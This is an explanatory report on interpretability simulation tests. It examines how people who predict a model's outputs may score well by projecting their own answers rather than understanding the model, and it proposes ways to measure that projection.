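# Whether people who predict a model correctly understand it or only share its answers

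## What a simulation test is and how someone can pass it without understanding the model

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Much of it produces explanations, such as a list of the words that most influenced a decision, or a paragraph a language model writes to explain its answer. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers often run a simulation test. A participant predicts what a model, called the target model, will output, and earns a point when the prediction matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Researchers usually take a high score to mean that the participant understands the target model, at least in part. But participants can also score well by doing the task themselves and assuming that the model does it the same way.

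In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests on a sentiment classifier, a neural network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One of the sentences is "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Suppose a participant correctly predicts that the classifier will label it positive, and earns the point. Her answer sheet doesn't show whether she studied the classifier's earlier outputs and noticed which words tend to affect its label, or knew nothing about the classifier and answered "positive" because she thought the reviewer liked the film.

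Another sentence from the same data is "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would call it negative, but the classifier calls it positive. A participant who reads it as negative and still predicts "positive" cannot have relied on her own opinion, so her correct prediction is some evidence that she understands the model. For her, this sentence is a disagreement item because her own answer differs from the model's output, and the bittersweet sentence is an agreement item because the two match. An item's type depends on the participant as well as the model. A reader who thought the funny moments made the review positive would agree with the classifier on both sentences.

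### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two standard forms of the test go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by cost. The most expensive evaluation has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The cheapest involves no people and measures a formal proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Simulation tests fall between these and have lay people do a simplified task.

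Doshi-Velez and Kim described forward simulation as a test in which a participant gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Hase and Bansal instead had participants predict outputs for new inputs, shown without explanations, because many explanations give the answer away. For example, LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each word of an input contributed to the output, also reports the model's predicted probability.

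Counterfactual simulation has changed more. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined showing participants an input, its output and an explanation, and asking what would have to change for the model to give some other, desired output. Later studies mostly use one of the "related variants" they also mentioned, in which participants see the original input with the model's output, then predict the output for an edited input. Hase and Bansal made this switch because predictions are easier to collect in quantity than creative edits. An algorithm writes their edits, which can leave odd English. For example, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" becomes "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the participant has to work out whether swapping "sucks" for "bothers" changes the label.

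### Why a correct prediction looked like understanding

These tests build on an older, stricter idea. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a model as simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Anyone who can do that will predict the output correctly and see everything that went into the decision. Nobody can do it for a large neural network. The behavioural test still requires people to predict the output correctly, but they no longer have to work through the calculations.

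The participant has to predict the model's behaviour on inputs she has not seen before, which is supposed to make up for the calculations she doesn't do. Hase and Bansal hold that someone who can do this understands why the model gives its outputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, say that a good explanation should leave people with a mental model, or working picture of how the system responds, that carries over to other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, say that an explanation that accurately describes the model's decision-making should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs.

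All of this supports the claim that people who understand a model can predict its outputs. A simulation test relies on the converse, that people who predict the outputs understand the model, and this also requires assuming that someone without that understanding would have predicted badly. The assumption is false for every review on which the film-review classifier and an ordinary reader agree. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) make the general point in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that a model is easier to simulate when its outputs match what people already expect.

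### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

In this literature, an explanation is information about how a model arrived at an output. For the "pretty much sucks" review, LIME shows that "funny" and "moment" count towards the positive label and that "sucks" counts against it with a weight of only −0.23. A reader can see from this that the classifier may have gone wrong by giving little weight to the word that tells a person the review is negative.

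Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They give the example of a text generator added to a model and trained on human-written explanations. It produces the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing guarantees that this reason reflects how the model made its decision. Chen and colleagues give the opposite example, a printout of the model's weights. It is perfectly faithful because the weights are the model, but people can hardly use it to predict anything.

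Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot recognise faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and need no explanation. Ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. A simulation test seems to avoid this problem, since people's predictions are checked against the model's actual output. Chen and colleagues even treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person.

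Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human-provided correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* do. A simulation test only partly avoids this problem. Its scoring doesn't use those labels, but participants still have the same ideas when they predict the model's answers.

### Own answers and projection

A participant projects when she predicts that the target model will give the answer she would give if she did the task herself. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a barn that an image classifier labels "flagpole". A participant who projects sees a barn and predicts "barn". Her prediction correctly describes the picture but doesn't match the classifier's label, which is why Yang and colleagues distinguish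 accuracy (matching the truth) from fidelity (matching the model).

With barns, a person's own answer is nearly always the correct one, but some tasks have no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied predictions of an AI's economic choices, such as how much risk to take. In these tasks, two kinds of projection can lead to different predictions. A cautious investor who expects the AI to be as cautious as she is shows self-projection. If she expects it to take the moderate risk that people in general would take, she shows what He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. In this report, "projection" on its own means self-projection, as in the barn case.

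According to one theory in philosophy and psychology, people predict each other in much the same way, by running their own decision-making on the other person's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines being in her opponent's seat, decides what she would play there, and expects her opponent to make that move. This process is also called simulation, although it is close to what a simulation test has to rule out. The chess player at least starts from her best guess at her opponent's beliefs and goals. A participant facing an unfamiliar classifier has little of that kind to start from, so her prediction tends to be her own reading, unaltered. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) applies this idea to explanations, proposing that people first attribute their own beliefs to the AI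 and then revise that attribution in light of the explanation.

Clear instructions do not stop people from using their own answers as predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explicitly tell participants to predict a "robot's" answer instead of giving the one they believe is correct. This guards against people misreading the task, but someone who follows the instruction may still conclude that the robot will answer as she would.

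### What a correct prediction can rest on

A correct prediction can rest on knowledge of how this particular model decides, on knowledge of the task, or on luck. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A participant who applies this explanation predicts that the model will also answer "yes" for penguins, even though she knows that penguins can't fly. If the model does answer "yes", her correct prediction rests on knowledge of the model. If the follow-up question had been about sparrows, anyone who knows a little about birds would have predicted "yes" without reading the explanation. A coin toss would have got either question right half the time.

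Luck is the easiest of these to handle, because someone guessing blindly between two outputs will score close to half over many items. Task knowledge does not average out this way. It helps on every agreement item, so adding more items of the same sort only gives a more precise measure of the same mixture of task knowledge and understanding of the model.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) objects to using raw prediction accuracy as a measure of explanation quality, because the participant may have guessed the output from the input alone, or the explanation may have stated the output. A stated output tells the participant something about the model, but only about that one case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about language models used as participants, which can solve the task directly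 without using the explanation.

Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the task can overlap. A participant who knows that a classifier is usually right knows something about the classifier, and she has good reason to predict that it will give the answer she would give. But she has no idea where it goes wrong. Some tests also rely on task knowledge deliberately. Chen and colleagues tell participants to follow the explanation wherever it applies and to fill the gaps with ordinary human knowledge. If the explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks, participants may infer that the model will say pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. A model that does not treat pigs as omnivores will answer "no", and the prediction will be wrong even though the model's answer is consistent with its explanation. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a confound when the new input is far from the original, because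 the test then partly measures whether the participant can guess what the model has learned about the world.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted an evaluation that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. But participants who know the task well and project their own answers onto the model will score higher on items where the model is right, even if the explanation is no better.

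### Why the difference matters in use

People most need to foresee a model's behaviour where it departs from what they expect. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who assumes the model shares her judgment would expect it to count asthma as a danger. She might predict its output correctly for most patients and still be wrong about those with asthma, whom it would harm if a hospital used it to decide who gets treated first.

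Lipton cares about which examples a model gets right as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over control is not expected to make results worse. If it errs on cases that people get right, supervision remains worthwhile, but the supervisor has to know which cases those are. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents this knowledge as a function *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which indicates whether the person trusts the AI to handle input *x* correctly. If someone assumes the model will answer as she would, and is confident in her own answers, her *m* returns T for every input.

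That kind of trust affects which tasks people give to a model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from the observation that people decide where to use a language model based on where they believe it will do well. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, a user who overestimates how closely the AI's choices match her own can end up worse off than she would be without the AI. More testing before release would not fully solve this problem because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail.

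Anyone designing or judging a simulation test therefore needs to ask how well a participant would score if they knew the task but nothing about the target model. A participant who only projects their own answers onto the model gets a score equal to the share of agreement items. How far scores in a real study can exceed that share depends on which items it uses, which model supplies the outputs, whether people have their own answers to the task, how the researchers score the predictions, and what controls they run.

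## Calculating what a participant's own answers would score

Suppose a researcher has a participant's own answer to every test item as well as her prediction of the model's output. Let *a* be her agreement rate, the share of items on which her own answer equals the model's output. Let *g* be the share of agreement items she predicts correctly, and *d* the share of disagreement items she predicts correctly. Her total score *S* is then

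*S* = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

If a participant projects on every item, *g* is 1 and *d* is 0, so *S* equals *a*, which is the own-answer baseline.

The table below uses made-up numbers to compare this pure projector with two other people. The tracker has studied the model and predicts its output with 80% accuracy on every item, whether or not she agrees with it. The coin-tosser picks at random between two possible outputs.

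| Participant | Agreement items | Disagreement items | Total when *a* = 0.85 | Total when *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure projector | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Tracker | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The projector beats the tracker by five points when agreement is 85%, but loses by thirty and does no better than the coin-tosser when agreement is 50%. She knows nothing about the model in either case. She outscores the tracker whenever the agreement rate is higher than the tracker's accuracy. The baseline can also fall below chance. Yang and colleagues used twice as many AI errors as correct classifications, so someone who classified every image correctly and always projected would score 33%.

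Each participant has her own baseline, because *a* depends on her answers. If one reader agrees with a classifier on 90% of the reviews and another on 70%, a score of 80% is below the first reader's baseline and above the second's. A participant can score below her baseline and still know a good deal about the model, as the tracker does when *a* is 0.85. A study should therefore report *g* and *d* separately as well as compare *S* with *a*.

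### Why the correct answers are a poor substitute

Many datasets come with correct labels, but a participant's own answers may differ from them. Assuming that the two match saves time and works for photographs of barns. It works less well when the task is telling a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier, another of Yang and colleagues' examples, because someone who doesn't know dogs may mistake one for the other. If the classifier makes the same mistake, she can predict its output correctly by projecting, and an analysis based on the correct label will count her prediction as foreseeing an error.

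Using the correct labels in place of the participant's own answers can distort the baseline by a large amount. Suppose a hypothetical task has two labels, and the model is right on 85% of the items and the participant on 80%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 71% of the items (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20). If they never err on the same item, they agree on 65%. If the participant misses every item the model misses, they agree on 95%. A researcher who uses the correct labels will calculate a baseline of 85% in all three cases.

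Projection is hardest to distinguish from understanding when the participant and the model make the same mistakes. In the 95% case, a pure projector correctly predicts all of the model's errors and 94% of its correct answers. Sorted by correct label, her results look like those of an expert on where the model fails. Such overlap is quite likely in practice, since an ambiguous review can mislead both a reader and a classifier.

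### When to ask for own answers

Researchers can collect own answers before the simulation test, after it, or from a separate group of people.

Asking participants for their own answers first means that the model's outputs and explanations have not yet influenced them. But participants may remember their answers and repeat them as predictions, which would exaggerate projection. Being asked for both their own answer and the model's could also reduce projection, by reminding them that the two may differ.

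He and colleagues collected people's own economic choices before asking them to predict the AI's. To check whether memory explained their results, they added a problem at the prediction stage that nobody had answered before, about how much of 200 tokens to give another participant. People who had given away more in similar problems still predicted that the AI would give more. This rules out simply repeating an earlier answer, although someone who remembers giving away a third of 100 tokens can easily predict a third of 200.

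Asking afterwards avoids the memory problem, but by then the test may have changed people's minds. For example, a reader might think "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" is negative until she reads an explanation that highlights the funny moment. If she then calls the review positive, the researcher will record an agreement item and assume projection could have produced her correct prediction, even though she may have learned from the explanation how the classifier would label the review. People may also adjust their own answers to match the predictions they have just made, which makes them look as if they were projecting even if they weren't.

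A separate group avoids both problems, because nobody answers both questions. However, the researcher then knows only how people in general answer each item, not how each participant would. Suppose 70% of readers call a review negative and the model calls it positive. If the researcher treats "negative" as everyone's own answer, this is a disagreement item, but 30% of pure projectors will still predict the output correctly because they read the review as positive themselves. A separate group can still provide a good estimate of the average baseline. The researcher calculates the share of the group whose answer matches the model's output on each item, then averages these shares over the test. The group has to resemble the participants, so radiologists' answers would not give a baseline for lay people reading the same scans.

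For most studies, it seems best to ask participants for their own answers first, then have them make predictions after a delay, with the items in a new order. It also helps to have some participants make predictions without giving their own answers first. If their predictions look the same as everyone else's, answering first probably had little effect on the predictions.

### Estimating how often a participant projects

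With a simple assumption about how people make predictions, a researcher can get more out of *g* and *d*. Suppose that on each item the participant projects with probability *q*. Otherwise she predicts from what she knows about the model, with accuracy *u*. Projecting always succeeds on agreement items and always fails on disagreement items, so

*g* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

*d* = (1 − *q*) × *u*

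Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *q* = *g* − *d*, and then *u* = *d* / (1 − *q*). For example, a participant who predicts 90% of agreement items and 40% of disagreement items correctly has *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.8. She projects half the time, and when she doesn't, she is right 80% of the time. On a task with two labels, the baseline for *u* is 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

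Putting these expressions into the formula for the total score gives *S* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *u*, so more projection raises the score whenever *a* is greater than *u*. On a test with 85% agreement, the participant in the example scores 82.5%. Suppose an explanation teaches her nothing about the model's decisions but convinces her that the model thinks as she does, so she now projects on every item. Her score rises to 85%, and the study records a positive explanation gain. On a test with 50% agreement, the same explanation would lower her score from 65% to 50%.

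These estimates need many disagreement items. A 40-item test with 85% agreement has only six, and the standard error of this participant's *q* would be about 0.21. With 20 items of each type, the standard error would be about 0.13. Even that estimate is too imprecise to say much about one person, so most studies will have to estimate *q* for groups.

The algebra also requires *u* to be the same on both types of item, which it often won't be. A participant might never project but have mostly learned how the model handles easy reviews, where she happens to agree with it. If she predicts 90% of agreement items and 40% of disagreement items correctly, the formula gives *q* = 0.5, although her true *q* is zero. The formula can also underestimate *q*, because an explanation that highlights a strange word may help most on disagreement items. If a participant projects half the time and otherwise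 has an accuracy of 0.6 on agreement items and 0.9 on disagreement items, the formula gives *q* = 0.35 instead of 0.5. A clearly negative *q* is a sign that the formula's assumptions are wrong, for example because the participant expects the AI to make mistakes and deliberately predicts the opposite of her own answer.

Memory researchers have used the same equations for decades, in what psychologist Larry Jacoby called the process-dissociation procedure. His participants completed word stems in two tests, one using words they had studied and the other using only new words. In the second test, they would use a studied word by mistake only if it came to mind automatically and they did not recollect studying it. *In defense of functional independence* explains that recollection is estimated by subtracting the rate of studied words in the second test from the rate in the first. Dividing the second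 test's rate by one minus that estimate gives the automatic influence. Recollection corresponds to *q* in these equations, and automatic influence to *u*.

*Attention, memory and consciousness*, a review of Jacoby's procedure, describes how he tested the assumption that the two processes are independent. If they are, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *In defense of functional independence* reanalyses data in which dividing people's attention cut the estimate of recollection from 0.25 to zero but barely changed the estimate of automatic influence, which went from 0.47 to 0.46. A designer of simulation tests can run a similar check by giving participants more examples of the model's behaviour, which should raise *u*. If *q* stays the same, the mixture model becomes more credible.

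The memory studies also give reasons for caution. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* found that estimates of familiarity, the supposedly automatic process, changed with the mix of items on the test. In a simulation test, a participant who keeps seeing surprising outputs may well project less, so a *q* estimated when she and the model agree on 85% of items may not apply when they agree on 50%. Jacoby himself got paradoxical results when the conditions encouraged people to produce a word first and then check whether they recognised it. A participant in a simulation test might also start from her own answer and then ask whether the model would give it. Projection and knowledge of the model would then be steps in one process, but the equations treat them as alternatives.

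Some models reverse the order. *ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, describes a version of process dissociation for a task in which people must quickly tell guns from tools. Automatic responses, which may reflect racial stereotypes, decide the answer only when controlled processing fails. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* uses similar equations for a task in which people may or may not see the same thing as an on-screen figure. In a simulation test with two labels, this order would mean that people use their own answers only when they don't know what the model will do. Scores of 90% and 40% would then mean that the participant knows the output on 30% of the items and gives her own answer on six-sevenths of the rest.

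Both versions fit those two scores perfectly, so the scores alone don't show which is right. But when an explanation teaches the participant more, her accuracy should rise equally on both types of item if she projects regardless of what she knows. If she projects only because she lacks knowledge, it should rise mostly on disagreement items.

### Using a regression

The mixture model suits tasks with a few fixed labels. For ratings or amounts of money, a regression is more convenient, and it also allows for differences between people and between items:

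prediction = *b* × own answer + *c* × model output + participant effect + item effect

The coefficient *b* measures projection by how much a participant's prediction changes with her own answer when the model's output stays the same. The coefficient *c* measures tracking by how much her prediction changes with the model's output when her own answer stays the same. If "positive" counts as +1 and "negative" as −1, the participant with scores of 90% and 40% has *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3. Her *c* is lower than her *u* of 0.8 because calculating *c* subtracts wrong predictions from right ones (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), and only half of her predictions draw on what she knows (0.6 / 2 = 0.3). Both orders described above give the same coefficients. For predictions with two options, researchers would usually fit a logistic regression, which changes the scale of the coefficients but not what each one measures.

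The participant effect accounts for some people saying "positive" more often than others, regardless of the review. The item effect accounts for anything that pushes everyone towards the same prediction, such as a glowing last line. With only one target model, the output for a given item is the same for every participant, so a separate fixed effect for each item absorbs the model's output and makes *c* impossible to estimate. Researchers can avoid this by treating the item effects as random draws from a common distribution, or by having different participants predict different models on the same items.

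To test an explanation, the researcher lets both coefficients differ between people who saw it and people who didn't. An explanation that informs people about the model should increase *c*. If it increases only *b*, it has made people more confident that the model agrees with them.

Noise in participants' own answers makes *b* too small, because the regression treats a careless click as a considered view. He and colleagues corrected for this by using people's choices in related problems, and the correction raised every estimate of projection they applied it to. Noise can also inflate *c*, because the model's output often matches the answer the participant would have given with more care. When participants' own answers and the model's outputs agree very often, the regression has few items from which to separate their effects.

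Psychologists who study couples measure accuracy and projection together in much the same way. In a study of 238 dating and married couples, Kenny et al. found that people were somewhat accurate about their partners, but that their tendency to assume their partners were similar to them was considerably stronger. *Accuracy and bias in perceptions of relationship authenticity* (2020) studied 107 couples and found both accuracy and assumed similarity when people judged how willing their partners were to increase intimacy. When people judged their partners' aversion to deception, it found strong assumed similarity and no evidence of accuracy.

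### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they tried to measure empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes an influential test by Dymond (1949). Two people who had just met rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence, and then guessed the other's ratings. Closer guesses earned a higher empathy score. But two people who always ticked the middle of the scale would also get a high score, even if neither understood the other.

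Researchers were comparing a judge's predictions with the other person's answers to measure accuracy, and with the judge's own answers to measure assumed similarity. Some reported correlations between the two measures as if they were findings about personality. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954; journal version 1955), Cronbach broke the scores into their algebraic components. He pointed out that the accuracy score already contains components of assumed similarity, so the two would overlap even if everyone answered at random.

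Cronbach divided accuracy into four components, which show that people can predict well without projecting and without understanding the individual. The component he called elevation is whether the judge uses the same part of the scale as other people do. For a classifier, the equivalent is knowing roughly how often it outputs "positive". A little of this information can help a lot. In a study by Lorge and Diamond that Cronbach cites, people estimated how many test-takers would pass various items. When the worst judges were told the difficulty of a few items, the correlation between their estimates and the true pass rates rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Differential elevation, another component, is whether the judge can tell whose answers are generally higher or lower than other people's.

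The remaining two components matter most for simulation tests. Stereotype accuracy is knowing how people in general answer each item, and differential accuracy is knowing how a particular person departs from that. A participant who dislikes a film review's subject may label the review negative herself but predict that the classifier will call it positive, because she realises most readers would. If she is right, she gets a disagreement item correct through stereotype accuracy, without knowing anything about this classifier. In the regression, her prediction would increase *c*. One remedy is to add other people's typical answer as a third predictor. A stronger one is to test people on two models that give different outputs for the same items, and see whether their predictions differ in the same way.

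Relying on what is typical, or on oneself, can still be sensible. Cronbach showed that a judge with poor information about individuals does better by treating them as nearly alike than by guessing how they differ. Kenny (2021), reviewing later research, notes that assuming others are like oneself can make people more accurate, because others often are similar.

Cronbach tried his method on eight job candidates at Cornell University who had interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers. Some were consistently better than others at the differential part of the task, with a reliability of 0.73 across items. But this consistency came from how different they assumed other people to be, which had a reliability of 0.79. Their ability to tell who would actually score higher on an item had a reliability of only 0.18. Eight people are far too few for a general conclusion, as Cronbach said.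 Still, when some participants consistently do well on a simulation test, it is worth checking whether they also agree with the model most often.

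## How strongly people assume that a model answers as they would

Two experiments give the best evidence on how much people project their own answers onto a model. Yang and colleagues used photographs, which have correct labels, and He and colleagues used economic choices, which don't.

### Predicting an image classifier

Yang and colleagues asked people to guess how a "robot" would label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. For each photograph, participants chose between two labels. If the robot had mislabelled the photograph, the options were the correct label and the robot's. If it had labelled the photograph correctly, the options were the correct label and one that the robot tended to confuse with it. Participants knew that the robot sometimes made mistakes, but not that it had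 mislabelled 100 of the 150 photographs. They got no feedback, so they couldn't learn how it tended to label pictures during the experiment.

The researchers compared people's scores with those of three idealised participants, shown in the first three rows below.

| Participant | Classifier correct (50 photographs) | Classifier wrong (100 photographs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
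| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Projector who recognises everything | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Control group (no explanation) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Group with full explanation | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The 76 people in the control group saw only the photographs and the labels. They predicted the classifier far better when it was right than when it was wrong. Random guessing would have produced a similar overall score, but it would have been equally accurate in both cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that people predict the classifier by projecting their own beliefs onto it.

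The effect of familiarity also suggests that people project their own answers onto the classifier. Seven other people rated whether they could match pictures of each pair of categories to the right labels. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. Projection would produce this pattern, because people who know what they are looking at will more often predict the correct label. Careless clicking or a general hunch about how often robots make mistakes would not produce it.

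### What the control group's scores could mean

Yang and colleagues never asked participants what they themselves thought the photographs showed. The projector in the table is always right about the photograph, but real people make mistakes. If everyone in the control group had projected on every trial, and had misjudged 15% of the photographs that the classifier got right and 32% of those it got wrong, their scores would have matched those in the table. Those error rates are plausible, because the photographs that the classifier got wrong were probably harder for people too, and the wrong label offered to participants was the one the classifier had chosen.

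Suppose instead that participants recognised every photograph. By the mixture formula from the previous section, they then projected 53% of the time, and their other predictions were right 69% of the time. The 69% is odd, since they had seen neither the classifier's outputs nor any explanation. A simpler explanation is that participants were in fact wrong about many of the photographs. Alternatively, they may have had some general sense of what confuses image classifiers. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites two earlier studies as showing that people can often predict when and how an AI will misclassify an image, though it adds that some AI mistakes puzzle people.

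The researchers used two different substitutes for people's own answers. In one analysis they used the correct labels, reasoning that people do well on ImageNet. In another they used the control group's predictions, reasoning that people project their own answers onto the model. The two substitutes can't both be accurate, because the control group's predictions differed from the correct label on more than a quarter of the photographs. The data are therefore consistent with people projecting anywhere from about half the time to always. Asking the participants to label the photographs themselves would have narrowed that range.

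### What the explanations changed

Another 66 people saw a full explanation consisting of two example photographs from each category and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. Yang and colleagues chose examples that would lead a second model, standing in for the participant, to the classifier's answer. These 66 people predicted more of the classifier's errors and somewhat fewer of its correct answers, for an overall explanation gain of about five points. The gain would have been about two and a half points if the classifier had been right on half the photographs and wrong on the other half.

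Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations reduce projection, and it probably is. It is less clear whether people also learned where the classifier goes wrong. With only two labels, anyone who picks the correct label less often will predict more of the classifier's errors and fewer of its correct answers. On the log-odds scale used in the regressions, the explanation raised success on errors by 0.49 and lowered success on correct answers by 0.43. One would expect shifts of such similar size if the explanation had mainly made people more willing to predict a mistake for any photograph.

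The study also tested the parts of the explanation separately. Across all conditions, saliency maps raised success at predicting the classifier's errors by 0.43 and lowered success at predicting its correct answers by 0.56, so they too seem largely to make people doubt the classifier whether or not it is right. They can still be informative in particular cases. In the barn photograph, the map gives the building less weight than the weathervane, which suggests that the classifier may have mistaken the weathervane for a flagpole. Maps also weakened the effect of familiarity, as we would expect if people were relying less on their own reading of the picture.

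Helpful examples had nearly the opposite effect. Compared with randomly chosen examples, they raised success on the classifier's correct answers by 0.77 and barely changed it on errors. People becoming more or less doubtful in general can't explain that pattern. But the random examples included some that would have misled the stand-in model, and when the researchers pooled both sorts, people who saw examples did no better than people who saw none. Some of the helpful examples' advantage may therefore come from bad examples making people's predictions worse in the random group.

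Yang and colleagues suggest that the good examples help people form a working idea of an unfamiliar category. Someone who has just learned what a silky terrier looks like will label the photograph better herself. If she then assumes that the classifier answers as she would, she will predict more of its correct answers, even if she has learned nothing about the classifier.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

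In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto turned the idea that people project first and revise afterwards into a mathematical theory. When people see a saliency map, according to the theory, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and they shift towards the label whose imagined map is the closer match. The theory writes this as Bayes' rule:

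P(label | map, image) ∝ P(map | label, image) × P(label | image)

The last term is what people expect without an explanation. The middle term depends on the similarity between the two maps, which runs from 0 to 1:

P(map | label, image) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The constant λ sets how strongly a poor match counts against a label. One image in the study had the labels "toaster" and "quill". As a made-up example, suppose a participant starts out 70% sure that the AI will say "toaster". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region she would outline for a toaster and 0.7 to the one she would outline for a quill. If λ is 3, the map favours "quill" by a factor of about 3.3, and the probability she gives "quill" rises from 30% to 59%.

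By the same formula, an explanation can strengthen projection. If the map had covered exactly the region she would have outlined for a toaster, she would have become more confident that the AI had answered "toaster", even if its answer was "quill".

The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group predicted the model's answers without maps and another with them. Two more groups outlined the regions they thought mattered for the correct label or for the alternative. Without maps, 73% of predictions matched the correct label. Maps raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points where the model was wrong and lowered it by about three where it was right. They reduced accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs, so a good theory has to predict decreases as well as increases.

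The theory predicted people's accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual accuracy across photographs. Part of that correlation comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers took from the group without maps. In a stricter test of whether comparing maps adds anything, the full theory predicted responses to unseen photographs better than the starting expectations alone. It also predicted them better than a version that measured similarity pixel by pixel.

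These results support the account of how people revise their expectations but provide less evidence about where those expectations come from. The researchers again did not collect participants' own answers, and the calculation would work just as well if people's starting expectations had nothing to do with projection.

### Predicting choices that have no correct answer

When a task has correct answers, someone who predicts that an AI will give the correct one may believe that the AI resembles her, or only that it is good at the task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI performance relative to their own, so many of them do not think of an AI as their equal. They can still have good reason to predict that it will give their own answers. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a photograph shows a silky terrier rather than a Yorkshire terrier,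 and believes that the classifier is right 95% of the time. Given those beliefs, the chance that the classifier labels it a silky terrier is 59% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05), so her own answer is still her best prediction.

He and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using choices on which people can reasonably differ. In January 2025, they had 300 people in the United States make nine choices for real money. In one, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and in another, how many to bet on a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the bet. They then read the instructions given to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting on behalf of a human user, and predicted its average choice. Each prediction within 10% of the right figure earned a bonus.

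The analysis separates the two kinds of projection with a formula for what a person expects the AI to choose:

expected AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Participants foresee some share of the gap between the AI's choices and people's, and *r* is that share. If *r* is 0, they expect the AI to choose as people do on average, which is complete anthropomorphic projection. Self-projection, measured by *ρ*, is how much a person's prediction changes with their own choice. Someone with an accurate picture of the AI would have an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0.

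Participants' estimated *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems, far below 1. For example, people gave away 27 of their 100 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave away 49, but the average prediction for GPT-4o was 32. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 57% of people cooperated and GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time, but the average prediction for GPT-4o was 51%.

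The estimates of *ρ* ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the problem with 100 tokens, if one participant gave away 10 more tokens than another, they predicted, on average, that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. He and colleagues could correct six of the nine estimates for noise in people's choices. Those six ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 before the correction and from 0.41 to 0.55 after it.

Participants made predictions for one problem they had not answered before, about sharing 200 tokens. The amount they had given away in any one of the other sharing problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4%. They seem to have been projecting their generosity, and not just a liking for large numbers.

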